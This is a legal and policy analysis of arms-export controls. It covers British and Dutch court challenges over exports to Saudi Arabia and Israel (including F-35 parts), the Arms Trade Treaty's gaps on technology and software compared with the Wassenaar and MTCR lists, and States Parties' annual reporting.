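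Court challenges in both countries depend on a domestic rule that refers to the treaty. A British minister may depart from the guidance for a good reason, but the Dutch decree does not allow this.

### British arms for Saudi Arabia

Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British group, challenged licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was leading a coalition bombing campaign in Yemen. CAAT argued that the coalition's record of striking civilians showed a clear risk of further violations. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2017, but on 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal allowed CAAT's appeal on one ground.

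CAAT had to show that the government's way of assessing the risk was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have adopted it. The Court of Appeal called this "a deliberately high threshold". It is not met merely because the judges would prefer a different process.

CAAT met this threshold because the government had not tried to decide whether earlier coalition strikes had broken the laws of war. Without an answer, officials could not sensibly estimate the risk of future violations.

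The Court of Appeal told the government to retake its decisions properly but did not cancel any licences. While it reconsidered them, the government stopped granting new licences for goods that might be used in Yemen. Exports under existing licences could continue.

In July 2020 the government announced that its new assessment had found some possible violations, which it described as isolated incidents that did not form a pattern. It concluded that there was no clear risk and began granting licences again. CAAT challenged this decision too, and the High Court dismissed the claim in June 2023.

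CAAT won a more careful assessment and a pause of about a year in new licences, but it did not stop the sales. This was because a court that reviews only the decision-making process cannot prevent a minister from correcting that process and reaching the same conclusion.

### F-35 parts for Israel

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, went to court on 7 December 2023 over British military exports to Israel. At the time, the government was satisfied that Israel was committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza. Its officials changed their assessment in July 2024, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effects on civilians. On 2 September 2024 the Business Secretary suspended licences for equipment that might be used in Gaza, but exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet.

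The exception exists because of how the F-35 programme works. Eight partner countries make the aircraft, and the United Kingdom supplies more parts than any of them except the United States. British factories are the only source of many critical components. The parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a shared stock called the Global Spares Pool. Israel is a customer, not a partner, but it can draw on the pool.

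The British government stopped exports of F-35 parts that it could identify as going to Israel, but it generally could not tell where a part sent to the pool would end up. The Defence Secretary advised that the only sure way to keep British parts out of Israeli aircraft was to stop supplying the whole programme, and that doing so would weaken NATO and damage American confidence in the United Kingdom.

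Al-Haq claimed that the exception broke several international obligations, including Articles 6 and 7 of the ATT. It argued for constructive knowledge under Article 6(3) and a more-likely-than-not test under Article 7. The government argued for actual knowledge under Article 6(3) and, under Article 7, for weighing the risk against the export's contribution to peace and security.

On 30 June 2025, after a four-day hearing, High Court judges Males and Steyn refused permission to bring the claim in *R (Al-Haq) v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*. They did not settle what the Arms Trade Treaty means. An English court can interpret a treaty that Parliament has not incorporated only if it must do so to answer a question of domestic law, a connection lawyers call a "domestic foothold".

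Al-Haq had a serious argument that the licensing criteria supplied one. In cases about victims of human trafficking, English judges had been willing to check whether official guidance met the requirements of a European convention, because the government had said that it was meant to. The licensing criteria contain a similar promise about the ATT. Males and Steyn gave three reasons why this did not help Al-Haq:

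- The decision was really about whether the United Kingdom would stay in a defence programme, which is a matter for ministers who answer to Parliament.
- The Business Secretary had not applied the criteria to these parts. He had made an exception to them, which the 2021 guidance allows if the government announces it to Parliament.
- Even if he had applied the criteria, the court would have asked only whether his view of international law was "tenable".

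Males and Steyn found the government's view tenable, meaning that a competent lawyer could reasonably defend it. That is a much weaker finding than that the view was correct. Al-Haq's reading of Article 7 could also be tenable, and an international court could still prefer it.

The judges also considered whether the decision was irrational. Al-Haq suggested that the government could tell the pool's operators not to send British parts to Israel. Keith Bethell, a Ministry of Defence official, gave evidence that this would need the agreement of all the partners. The judges accepted his evidence and agreed with the government that it had no realistic prospect of persuading the partners.

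Al-Haq's other main criticism was that the government had studied in detail the harm from leaving the programme but had not made a similar estimate of the harm to people in Gaza. Males and Steyn acknowledged that even the secret evidence contained no further estimate of how likely or grave Israeli violations would be. But they held that the minister could rationally conclude that no such estimate would change his decision.

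This is the least satisfying part of the ruling, because it is hard to know that one risk outweighs another without knowing roughly how large each one is. The judges had a stronger basis for observing, when they rejected a different argument, that stopping the supply of British parts would not remove the danger to life in Gaza.

### The appeal and the value of an exception

Al-Haq asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge the ruling. All three judges refused on 12 November 2025 in *R (Al-Haq) v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Dingemans, 2025). The licences for F-35 parts stayed in force.

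Dingemans relied mainly on the factual finding that the Business Secretary had set the criteria aside, which he saw no basis for overturning. Al-Haq accepted that if the finding stood, its other arguments about the criteria could not win the appeal. Dingemans was willing to suppose that the Court of Appeal might describe the limits on judges' powers differently from the High Court, but he would not hear an appeal that was bound to fail just to clarify the law. He also noted that lawyers should not normally cite either judgment as authority unless it contains a legal principle not found elsewhere.

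The result leaves some room for a future claim against a minister who says he has followed the criteria. CAAT won a claim of this kind in 2019. The government was harder to challenge in Al-Haq's case because it admitted making an exception.

A minister who approves a risky export may be safer from judicial review if she accepts that there is a clear risk and announces an exception on national security grounds than if she says there is no clear risk. A court can examine how she concluded that there was no clear risk. If she announces an exception, the court can still check that she had a good reason for departing from the policy, but it will defer heavily to her if the reason concerns defence. This gives ministers an awkward incentive to use exceptions, which allow exports despite the danger that the criteria are meant to prevent. An exception does harm the minister politically, because she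 has to defend it in public.

In response to the appeal ruling, Al-Haq said that the courts had not found the exports compatible with international law and had only confirmed that they could not decide the question. This is mostly right, although the High Court also said, as a fallback, that the government's view was tenable.

In *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* (2025), CAAT objected that the government could give no upper limit to the crimes that the need to supply F-35 parts would outweigh. Dingemans described the government's case in nearly those terms, but he also quoted an earlier order by another appeal judge, Andrews, who noted that the government had not claimed that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. The government therefore left open the possibility of a limit but did not say where it might be.

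### The Dutch F-35 case

The Netherlands hosts one of the programme's three regional warehouses, in Woensdrecht. The United States owns the parts stored there, but exporting them requires a Dutch licence. A permanent licence from 2016 allowed deliveries to Israel and other countries. After the war in Gaza began, the Dutch trade minister reassessed this licence and left it unchanged.

Three Dutch organizations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, asked a court to stop the deliveries. They used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases.

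| Date | Who decided | Decision | Direct exports to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | District court in The Hague | Refused to order a halt | Continued |
| 12 February 2024 | Appeal court in The Hague | Ordered a halt within seven days | Stopped |
| 3 October 2025 | Supreme Court | Overturned the appeal ruling and ordered a new assessment within six weeks | Remained stopped |
| 3 October 2025 | Dutch government | Kept the ban | Remained stopped |

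The district court was satisfied that the government had "weighed the relevant interests", according to TRT World's *Dutch court rejects bid to halt transfer of F-35 jet parts*. The appeal court examined the evidence itself and found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s to commit serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza. The minister then changed the licence to exclude Israel.

The government appealed, arguing that the judges had interfered in foreign policy. In November 2024 the Advocate General, the Supreme Court's independent adviser, recommended upholding the ban. The court instead took a middle position.

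The Dutch Supreme Court agreed with the government that a minister has no duty to reassess a licence when circumstances change. But a minister who does reassess one must apply the criteria in the ATT and the EU rules, and may no longer allow exports under the licence if he finds a clear risk of serious violations. The appeal court had found that the minister did not apply this test in 2023. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court erred by then applying the test itself instead of ordering him to redo the assessment.

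The Dutch Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to make a new decision and left the export ban in place until he did. TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling* reports that, within hours of the ruling, the government said it would be "unreasonable" to resume exports to Israel in the current circumstances. The government said it had appealed to defend its control of foreign policy, and that the appeal was separate from the situation in Gaza.

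The claimants therefore lost the argument about who should assess the risk but kept the ban they had won in 2024. The government made its own decision, though it might not have stopped the deliveries in the first place without the appeal court's order. After that order, the defence ministry looked for ways to supply the parts from other countries, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS cited in *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), on the Dutch opinion site *Joop*.

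The ban also had a large gap. According to Males and Steyn, the Dutch government treated the country where a part is used in manufacturing as the part's final destination. A part sent to an American factory could therefore reach Israel inside a finished aircraft. Campaigners challenged this practice, but a Dutch court refused to restrict exports to other countries from which the parts might later go to Israel. Another challenge was pending when Males and Steyn wrote. They saw no evidence that the Netherlands was restricting indirect exports more than the United Kingdom was.

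The Supreme Court's ruling gives ministers an incentive to leave old licences alone. A minister who reopens one has to apply the international criteria, and a court may review the result, whereas leaving it alone may avoid both. This matters most for permanent licences like the one from 2016, since the criteria do apply when a firm requests a new licence.

The ruling fits the wording of the ATT, which only encourages reassessment. But Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticizes the Supreme Court for giving less weight to the purpose of the rules than the EU's court usually does. Giving it more weight might have led to a partly different outcome.

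### The request for a wider Dutch ban

A separate group of organizations, including Al-Haq, asked the Dutch courts for a general ban on arms exports to Israel and on trade with Israeli settlements. The district court in The Hague refused in December 2024, and the appeal court upheld that decision in November 2025.

The Dutch appeal judges found "a serious risk" that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, according to *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by GLAN, a legal campaign group that worked with Al-Haq on the British case. The judges did not reject the claimants' view of the war, but they left it to the government to choose how to respond.

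The request for a general ban was harder to grant than the one about F-35 parts. In the F-35 case, Oxfam Novib and its partners had challenged one licence for one kind of equipment, so a judge could compare the minister's assessment with the legal test. A general ban would also cover goods with little connection to Gaza and licence applications that nobody had made yet.

The British government drew a similar distinction in September 2024, when it decided not to suspend all military licences for Israel, some of which covered training aircraft or air-defence components. Males and Steyn also rejected Al-Haq's challenge to that decision, because a complete suspension would have gone beyond the licensing criteria and served as a political signal.

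### How the courts compare

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the legal test | Government guidance that refers to the ATT | A binding decree, the ATT and the EU Common Position |
| Deference | Very high on defence; treaty questions may be outside the court's powers | Great restraint; the minister assesses the risk |
| Standing | Campaign groups, including a foreign one, obtained hearings | Campaign groups obtained rulings on the merits |
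| Secret evidence | Closed hearing and closed judgment in Al-Haq's case | None mentioned in the Supreme Court's summary |
| Remedy when the claimant won | A new decision, with no immediate ban | A halt in 2024, replaced by a new assessment in 2025 |

Standing, the right to bring a case, was not the main obstacle in either country. The British judges rejected Al-Haq's claim because of what it asked them to decide, not because Al-Haq was a Palestinian organization. The Dutch Supreme Court said the export rules are partly meant to protect individual civilians. This helps claimants, because Dutch civil law generally lets them rely on a rule only if it protects the kind of interest at stake.

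Secret evidence was a bigger difficulty for Al-Haq. It included the agreement between the F-35 partners, so Al-Haq's own lawyers could not use the agreement to test the claim that the United Kingdom was unable to divert parts from Israel. Special advocates, security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent an excluded party's interests, took over that part of the case. After seeing the evidence, one of them, Tim Buley, accepted that the United Kingdom could not keep its parts from Israel by acting alone.

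His concession makes the government's claim more believable, but the public cannot check whether the partners were as unwilling to cooperate as the judges concluded. The Dutch Supreme Court had less need to examine such evidence because it did not assess the risk itself.

British and Dutch courts differ less in their deference to ministers than their different legal routes suggest. Judges in both countries think ministers are better placed than courts to assess a foreign army's conduct. But the Dutch Supreme Court was willing to tell the minister which legal test to apply, even in a case about the F-35 programme, while the British judges would not do so once the minister had announced an exception.

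### Whether judges should decide

The case for litigation is that without it, a government may be the only judge of its own arms sales. Jennine Walker, a lawyer at GLAN, said after the British appeal that Parliament and the courts had both failed to hold the government to account. Even limited review can have practical effects. The 2019 ruling made British officials examine evidence they had avoided judging, and the Dutch appeal court stopped deliveries the minister had allowed.

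The influence of lawsuits is harder to judge when governments make the decisions themselves. The British government suspended many licences while Al-Haq's case was waiting to be heard, but it had begun reviewing exports to Israel on 9 October 2023, two months before Al-Haq filed its claim.

British judges have given several reasons for caution. Ministers have access to intelligence and expert advice that judges lack, and voters can remove them. A ruling on the F-35 programme would also affect other countries, because the partners are bound by the same Geneva Conventions. In a 2008 case about a corruption inquiry into a Saudi arms contract, Lord Bingham, then a senior judge, warned that officials might stop trying to follow international obligations if doing so gave courts a reason to overturn their decisions. The warning is plausible, but the promise to respect the ATT gives less assurance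 if nobody outside the government can check whether it is kept.

Dutch government lawyers added that a ban would achieve nothing because the United States would supply Israel instead, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. The United States might have done so, but Article 7 of the ATT concerns what the buyer could do with the exported arms, not whether it could get them elsewhere. If another willing supplier were a sufficient excuse, two exporters could each justify a sale by pointing to the other.

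The objection that judges should not run foreign policy is strongest when they decide for themselves whether a foreign army is likely to commit war crimes, as the Dutch appeal court did, and weaker when they only require a minister to apply a test the government has already accepted. The Dutch Supreme Court's approach respects that distinction and still gives the treaty some force. The treaty would have more force if ministers also had to reassess a licence when a war changes the risk.

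## Technology, software and dual-use goods outside the Arms Trade Treaty

The F-35 cases in Britain and the Netherlands were about physical parts. A company can also help a foreign air force by emailing it a design or teaching its engineers to build an aircraft. The ATT covers neither, although the control lists of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement cover both.

### Which items the treaty covers

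Article 2(1) of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds the ammunition that these weapons fire, launch or deliver. Hand grenades seem to fall outside the treaty because soldiers throw them instead of firing them from a listed weapon. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the weapons.

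Article 5 requires each State Party to keep a national control list. Governments write their own definitions, but those for the first seven categories may not be narrower than the descriptions used in the UN Register of Conventional Arms when the treaty entered into force in 2014. Governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports to the Register. Other UN documents set a similar minimum for small arms and light weapons, but Article 5 sets none for ammunition or parts.

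*Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Holtom, 2021) explains that the negotiators chose the Register because its categories were well established and had changed little. They wanted governments to be certain about the minimum the treaty covers. But the treaty also inherited the Register's gaps. The Register leaves out ground-to-air missiles, except those a person can carry, so a State Party may leave a long-range air-defence missile off its list. The Register's general threshold for warships is 500 tonnes, far more than a small explosive sea drone weighs. Control Arms describes uncrewed maritime systems as outside the treaty's scope.

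Ammunition and parts also carry fewer duties than complete weapons.

| Duty of a State Party | Complete weapons | Ammunition and parts |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the prohibitions in Article 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Assess an export under Article 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate imports and transit where necessary | Yes | No |
| Regulate brokering | Yes | No |
| Take measures against diversion | Yes | No |
| Keep export records for at least ten years | Yes | No |
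| Report exports and imports every year | Yes | No |

The treaty requires a government to assess the sale of a million rifle cartridges before approving it, but not to keep a record of the sale. This omission was partly a concession to the United States, which had said during the negotiations that it would not accept duties to report, mark or trace ammunition.

### Why the negotiators left out technology

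In July 2011 Roberto García Moritán, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, circulated a draft much broader than the final treaty. It covered technology and equipment designed exclusively to develop, make or maintain the listed weapons. Campaign groups wanted this scope, as did the United Kingdom and other European governments, which already controlled military technology at home. China wanted to stay close to the Register's seven categories of major weapons.

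The Register covers only weapons, so negotiators would have had to write new definitions for technology, and many governments had no system for enforcing them. Some developing countries also feared that controls on military technology would spread to civilian technology. The treaty's only mention of technology, a line in the preamble, reflects this fear by stating that regulating arms should not hamper legitimate trade in "materiel, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes".

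The negotiating conferences worked by consensus, so a clause that several governments disliked was hard to keep. By 2012 the draft no longer covered technology, but it still applied to the eight categories "at a minimum". The final text dropped that phrase too, and instead encourages governments to apply the treaty to "the broadest range of conventional arms".

Article 2(2) defines a transfer as export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering. Licensed production, in which a company lets a foreign factory make its weapon, is not on the list. The treaty covers any finished weapons or kits that the company ships to the factory, but not the permission or instructions to make the weapon.

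### What the clubs' lists cover

Both clubs define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. The definition therefore covers an engineer's spoken explanation as well as a written document.

| Item | ATT minimum | Wassenaar's munitions and dual-use lists | MTCR Annex |
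|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weapons | Eight categories | A wider range of military equipment | Rockets and drones above set thresholds |
| Parts | Those that allow assembly of a listed weapon | Listed military and dual-use parts | Listed subsystems and components |
| Machines for making weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian goods with military uses | No | Yes, if listed | Yes, if useful for missiles or drones and listed |

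The clubs do not require a licence for sharing information that is already public or for basic scientific research. When a government approves the export of an item, the buyer may normally also receive the minimum information needed to install, operate and maintain it. The information needed to manufacture it requires separate approval.

Many States Parties use the clubs' lists in their national controls. Holtom found 33 governments in the 63 initial reports public in February 2021 that named the EU's Common Military List, Wassenaar's Munitions List or both as a source for their own lists. He put the true number at 38 or more, counting all 27 EU members and the 11 other States Parties that belong to Wassenaar. The EU's list closely follows Wassenaar's and includes software and technology.

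A German company needs a licence to email the design of a tank abroad, though the ATT does not require one. The EU's Common Position on arms exports also applies its eight criteria to electronic transfers and to exports for licensed production. A State Party outside the EU can copy the EU's military list without applying a risk test to technology.

Governments outside the clubs often have less complete lists. At a meeting of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation in March 2026, El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo said they were still drawing up consolidated lists, though they already had laws on firearms, ammunition and explosives. Saferworld, a peace organization that has helped the Gambia with its controls, advised such countries to adopt an established international list.

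According to Control Arms, only 53 of the 118 States Parties regulate parts, although Article 4 requires all of them to. Most of the 53 belong to the EU or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Holtom found 52 such states in the public reports of 2021, so either little has changed in five years or the newer figure is based on much the same reports. Some of the other 65 may regulate parts without having said so publicly.

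The clubs help outsiders use their lists, which saves a small government years of technical work. Wassenaar officials explained the Munitions List to the ATT working group in 2018, and New Zealand presented a model list for Pacific island states. The Wassenaar Arrangement says it held a technical briefing for non-members on recent changes in 2025.

### Controlling an export that nobody can see

An intangible transfer of controlled technology needs a licence, just as a shipment does. Before an engineer emails a technical drawing to a customer abroad, her company should check whether the drawing is on the control list and, if it is, apply to its government for a licence. Many countries apply the same rule to a company that puts the file on a server and gives a foreign customer the password. The United States also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country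 as an export.

Controls on technology and software are hard to enforce. Customs officers can open a crate, but emails do not pass through customs, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so no missing item reveals the transfer. Encryption hides the contents of a message even from someone who intercepts it. Training is harder still to trace, because an engineer carries the information in her head and may pass it on over several months.

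Governments therefore depend heavily on companies to police themselves. They expect each company to identify its controlled files, restrict who can open them, and keep records that inspectors can check. Wassenaar members agreed guidance on intangible transfers in 2006, and in 2025 they updated their advice on companies' internal compliance programmes for dual-use items. These measures work best with honest companies that might otherwise make a mistake. Someone who means to break the law can use a private email account, and the authorities may find out only if a colleague reports it.

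The case of John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, shows how much export control depends on people inside an institution. Roth gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project and took some project material to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the data was controlled. A jury convicted him in 2008. Without a colleague who understood the rules, the authorities might never have learned of the export.

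ATT members are still working on the easier problem of recognizing physical goods. The Republic of the Philippines' *Challenges related to the Scope of the Treaty* (2026) suggests identifying items on control lists by their Harmonized System codes, the international numbers that customs officers use to classify goods. This could help an officer identify an unfamiliar machine part, but software or technical data sent by email has no customs code.

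### An armed drone in four deliveries

Suppose a company in Germany, which belongs to the ATT, Wassenaar and the MTCR, sells armed drones to a customer in a country outside all three. Each drone can carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. The company sends ten finished drones, then enough parts to build ten more. It then emails the complete design files, and afterwards spends six months teaching the customer's engineers to manufacture the drone.

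| Delivery | ATT | Wassenaar | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drones | Yes, as combat aircraft | Yes | Yes, Category I |
| A complete kit of parts | Yes | Yes, for listed parts | Yes, for listed parts |
| Design files by email | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training in how to build the drone | No | Yes | Yes |

Finished drones are the simplest case, although the treaty does not mention them. UN expert groups concluded in 2006 and again in 2013 that the Register's category for combat aircraft already included armed drones. The category's heading did not mention them until after another expert review in 2016, too late to change the minimum coverage the treaty requires. A government could cite the old heading to argue that armed drones are exempt, but the experts' earlier conclusions make this a weak argument.

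Whether the treaty covers the second delivery depends on how the company packs it. According to Holtom, negotiators generally saw Article 4 as a way to stop exporters from evading the treaty by sending a weapon in pieces. A crate with everything needed to build a drone is clearly covered. But the company could send wings in January, engines in March and sensors in May, so that no single shipment contained a complete drone. A government that read Article 4 narrowly could treat each shipment as outside the treaty, and might also exclude an individual spare part for an F-35. Some governments avoid this problem by controlling any part specially designed for military use, as the EU and Wassenaar lists do.

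The ATT does not apply to the third and fourth deliveries, the files and the training, yet these could matter most because the customer might use them to build hundreds of drones without asking Germany again. The treaty would require Germany to assess the risk of selling ten drones but not the risk of helping the customer produce them. German law would still require a licence for the files and the training, and the MTCR's presumption of denial would apply because the drone is in Category I. If the drone could fly only 200 km, the MTCR would not normally cover it, but Wassenaar's Munitions List still would.

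Russia's production of Shahed attack drones is an example of this kind of transfer. Iran first supplied finished drones, then helped Russia make them at a factory in Tatarstan. Neither country is a party to the ATT. If both had been, the treaty would have applied to the finished drones and any kits, but not to the designs or training. Both export-control clubs control such technology, but their rules did not bind Iran because it belongs to neither. An ATT that covered technology would not have bound Iran either unless Iran had joined it.

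### The 2026 debate about scope

At the March 2026 working-group meeting, several delegations wanted the treaty's members to pay more attention to dual-use technology and the blurred line between civilian and military uses, and some raised artificial intelligence. Others said small arms and parts were still the priority for many countries. The chair, Philippe Lejeune of France, acknowledged the interest in dual-use technology but reminded delegations that the ATT "applies to conventional arms".

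The main proposal was to set up an informal technical group to review the control lists that governments have published and make general recommendations. Some delegations worried that it would duplicate existing work and stretch small delegations even further. SIPRI (2021) suggested a similar idea, a platform for regular discussion of the treaty's scope and for clarifying its wording on transfers and ammunition.

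The August conference postponed the decision and, according to the ATT Secretariat, asked the working group to continue discussing scope, control lists and the possible value of an informal group, "taking into account existing multilateral regimes and their control lists". Control Arms had warned that repeated calls for "continued dialogue" would broaden the agenda without giving it direction. It wanted practical ways to close the gaps in the list of weapons.

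The Republic of the Philippines' *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies in Conventional Arms* (2026) offered wording for the conference's outcome document. The wording was meant to strengthen risk assessment, transfer controls and accountability for unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons, and to prevent their diversion. The conference's decisions on implementing the treaty do not mention drones.

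### Interpreting the treaty or amending it

Article 20 of the Arms Trade Treaty has allowed States Parties to propose amendments since December 2020, but their conference may consider them only every three years, probably next in 2027. The Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least 180 days before the conference. Within 120 days of circulation, a majority of the 118 States Parties, at least 60, must support discussing it.

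The conference must try to reach consensus on an amendment. If it cannot, three quarters of the States Parties present and voting can adopt one. At the August 2026 conference, which 91 States Parties attended, 69 votes would have been enough if all of them had voted. The amendment would then need formal acceptance by a majority of all the States Parties. It would bind only those that accepted it, so a government that did not want to control technology could decline, and the treaty would cover technology for some parties but not for others.

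Interpreting the treaty is quicker than amending it, because a government can follow an interpretation agreed at the conference without asking its parliament to ratify anything. States Parties could agree, for example, that armed drones are combat aircraft and that parts sent in instalments count as a kit. An amendment might also reopen compromises from 2013 that some members still dislike, and a longer list of duties could deter countries that are thinking of joining. Members that have not yet written a basic control list have little reason to want a more demanding one.

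Holtom raises the possibility of linking the treaty automatically to the Register, so that each change to the Register would also change the treaty's minimum. This would have brought in the 2016 wording on drones without a separate negotiation. But it would let a UN expert group, which can include people from countries outside the treaty, propose changes to the legal duties of the treaty's members. It also would not extend the treaty to technology, which the Register does not cover.

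States cannot fill that gap by interpreting the treaty broadly either, because a training course is not a part or component on any reasonable reading. Without an amendment, the realistic option is for more governments to copy the clubs' lists into their own law, including the entries on software and technology. China's complaint about who writes the clubs' rules would then apply to more countries. China nevertheless attended the August conference that asked the working group to take the clubs' lists into account.

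## Annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

Every State Party to the ATT must report each year on the weapons it has exported and imported. The treaty's reporting duties, like its risk test, do not cover technology or training.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 requires two kinds of report. The initial report describes a new State Party's control system, including its laws and control list, and is due within a year of the treaty taking effect for that country. Governments should also report new measures "when appropriate". According to Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026), an ATT Secretariat presentation, 94 of the 116 states that owed an initial report had filed one by August 2026, and 23 of these reports were closed to the public. Governments had filed only eight updates, so some initial reports probably describe systems that have since changed.

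The annual report is due by 31 May and covers the previous calendar year. It lists exports and imports of the treaty's eight categories of weapon, and a government with nothing to list must still send a "nil" report. Governments can report authorized transfers, meaning the licences they granted, or actual deliveries. The treaty sets no format, but according to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a Stimson Center study, members generally understand that a report should give at least the number or value of the weapons and the other country involved.

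Article 13(3) lets a government leave "commercially sensitive or national security information" out of its report. About three in ten reporting governments restrict the whole report to the Secretariat and other States Parties, an option the treaty does not mention. The treaty requires reports to be "made available, and distributed to States Parties", which leaves it unclear whether the public has a right to see them.

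### One order of rifles in two reports

A sale between two States Parties should appear in both countries' reports, so that a reader can check one against the other. The entries often do not match, even when both governments report honestly.

Suppose Germany licenses the export of 1,000 rifles to New Zealand in 2024. The first 400 arrive that November and another 300 in 2025, and then New Zealand cancels the rest. Germany reports export licences for small arms, so it lists 1,000 rifles for 2024. New Zealand reports actual imports of small arms, so it lists 400 for 2024 and 300 for 2025. Both countries have reported correctly, and Germany notes in its report that licences set maximum quantities and can run for more than a year. But a reader who compares the 2024 reports cannot tell whether the other 600 rifles are late, cancelled or stolen.

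For major weapons, Germany reports deliveries, which are easier to match. The buyer's reporting habits matter too. If the same rifles had gone elsewhere, the public would have found even less, judging by how these governments reported for 2024:

| Buyer's country | What its 2024 report would show the public |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Nothing, because its import figures leave out other EU members |
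| Mexico | The number of rifles, but not which country exported them |
| Botswana | The number and value, with the exporter given as "various" |
| Philippines | Nothing, because the report is closed |
| Guinea | Nothing, because it had filed no report by October 2025 |

The Czech government says the missing transfers appear in the export reports of other EU members. Omitting them avoids counting a transfer twice, but it also removes a second entry against which those reports could be checked.

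### How many governments report

Reports for 2024 were due in 2025. The figures below come from the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) and Nijs's earlier *Status of Reporting* (2026), which he presented to the group in March 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports due for 2024 that governments had filed | 68% (77 of 113) |
| The same share among the 61 states that already owed a report for 2015 | 83% |
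| States Parties that had filed every annual report they owed | 63% |
| Filed reports for 2024 closed to the public | 31% |

If 31 per cent of the 77 reports were closed, the public could read about 53, or about 47 per cent of the 113 reports due. The figures also imply that only about half of the 52 states that joined later had filed for 2024.

The reporting rate for any one year keeps rising because governments file overdue reports long after the deadline. The rate for 2020 was 54 per cent when the Secretariat first presented it and is now 75 per cent. The Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles together filed 11 overdue reports between March and August 2026, going back to 2017.

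The current reporting rates are 87 per cent for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025, but comparing them is misleading because governments have had ten years to submit their reports for 2015 and only a few months to submit those for 2025. The rates that the Secretariat first presented each year are a fairer comparison. They fell from 72 per cent for 2015 to 54 per cent for 2017, and have since moved between 54 and 64 per cent with no clear trend.

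States had submitted 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, according to Nijs's August figures, and 30 per cent of those submitted were closed to the public. About 43 per cent of the reports due were therefore public, a share that will probably rise as late reports arrive.

### Why reports are missing

The Secretariat attributes the low rates partly to the growing number of members without an established control system. A government that does not license arms imports has no licensing records to use in its report. At the March meeting, delegations also mentioned staff shortages and poor coordination between agencies.

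Paraguay told the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting that its digital records can trace a weapon from import to end user, but it still has trouble combining information from different institutions and reconciling its administrative records with customs data. In Cameroon, the treaty's trust fund paid for a project that produced a manual for the officials who compile the report.

By October 2025, 23 States Parties had never filed any of the annual reports they owed, and 17 of them were on the UN's lists of least developed countries or small island developing states. They may lack the means to report. But nine countries on those lists, including Benin, Lesotho and Sierra Leone, had filed their 2024 reports on time, so poverty makes reporting harder but does not prevent it.

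Some missing reports are harder to excuse. Stohl and Bramlett list five States Parties that reported on 2024 to the UN Register of Conventional Arms but not under the ATT: Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname. These governments had evidently collected some data, and they could have submitted a copy of their Register form under the ATT if it included small arms. Secrecy is an unlikely motive because Register reports are public. The five probably gave the ATT report little priority, although some may have lacked the small-arms figures.

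France had not filed its 2024 report by October 2025 either, four months after the deadline, although it reports to its parliament on arms exports every year. Such delays are clearly not due to the lack of a control system.

The available evidence does not show how many governments are unable to report and how many are unwilling. Governments that file nothing rarely explain why, and other members have not pressed them very hard. In March 2026 members expressed concern about the low reporting rate, but nobody proposed a new initiative to help when the chair invited them.

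### Closed reports and withheld figures

Closing a report is more clearly a choice, because the government has already compiled it. The share of reports that were closed rose from 8 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2020 and has stayed at 30 per cent or more since.

Ten governments kept their ATT reports for 2024 private but reported publicly to the UN Register for the same year. One of them, China, reported exports of major weapons to the Register. It may have wanted to keep its small-arms trade private, since the ATT requires governments to report small arms and the Register only invites them to. That would not explain why Lithuania and Slovakia kept their ATT reports private, because both published their small-arms exports and imports in the Register. Cyprus reported to the Register that it had transferred nothing. These governments seem to protect very little by keeping their ATT reports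 private, and may do so more out of habit than for security.

The war in Ukraine has given some governments a stronger reason for secrecy, because Russia could use exact figures to estimate Ukraine's stocks. At least five governments withheld details of their 2024 exports to Ukraine. Belgium named the type of missile it had sent but not the number, and the Netherlands did the same with F-16 aircraft. Poland left out its donations entirely. The Belgian and Dutch entries show that a government can withhold a sensitive figure and still publish the rest of its report, including the type of weapon and its destination.

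Some governments have also changed how much they publish. Finland kept its report for 2022 private, published only its exports for 2023, and returned to full public reporting for 2024. In 2025, Paraguay made its reports private after years of publishing them.

### The UN Register and Wassenaar's exchange

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and invites every UN member to report to it. Wassenaar members report to one another in confidence, and subscribers to the Hague Code share their declarations in the same way.

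| | ATT annual report | UN Register | Wassenaar exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States Parties | Any UN member | Members |
| Duty to report | Legal | None | Political |
| Transfers | Exports and imports of listed weapons | Exports and imports of major weapons and small arms | Arms deliveries and sensitive dual-use sales to non-members |
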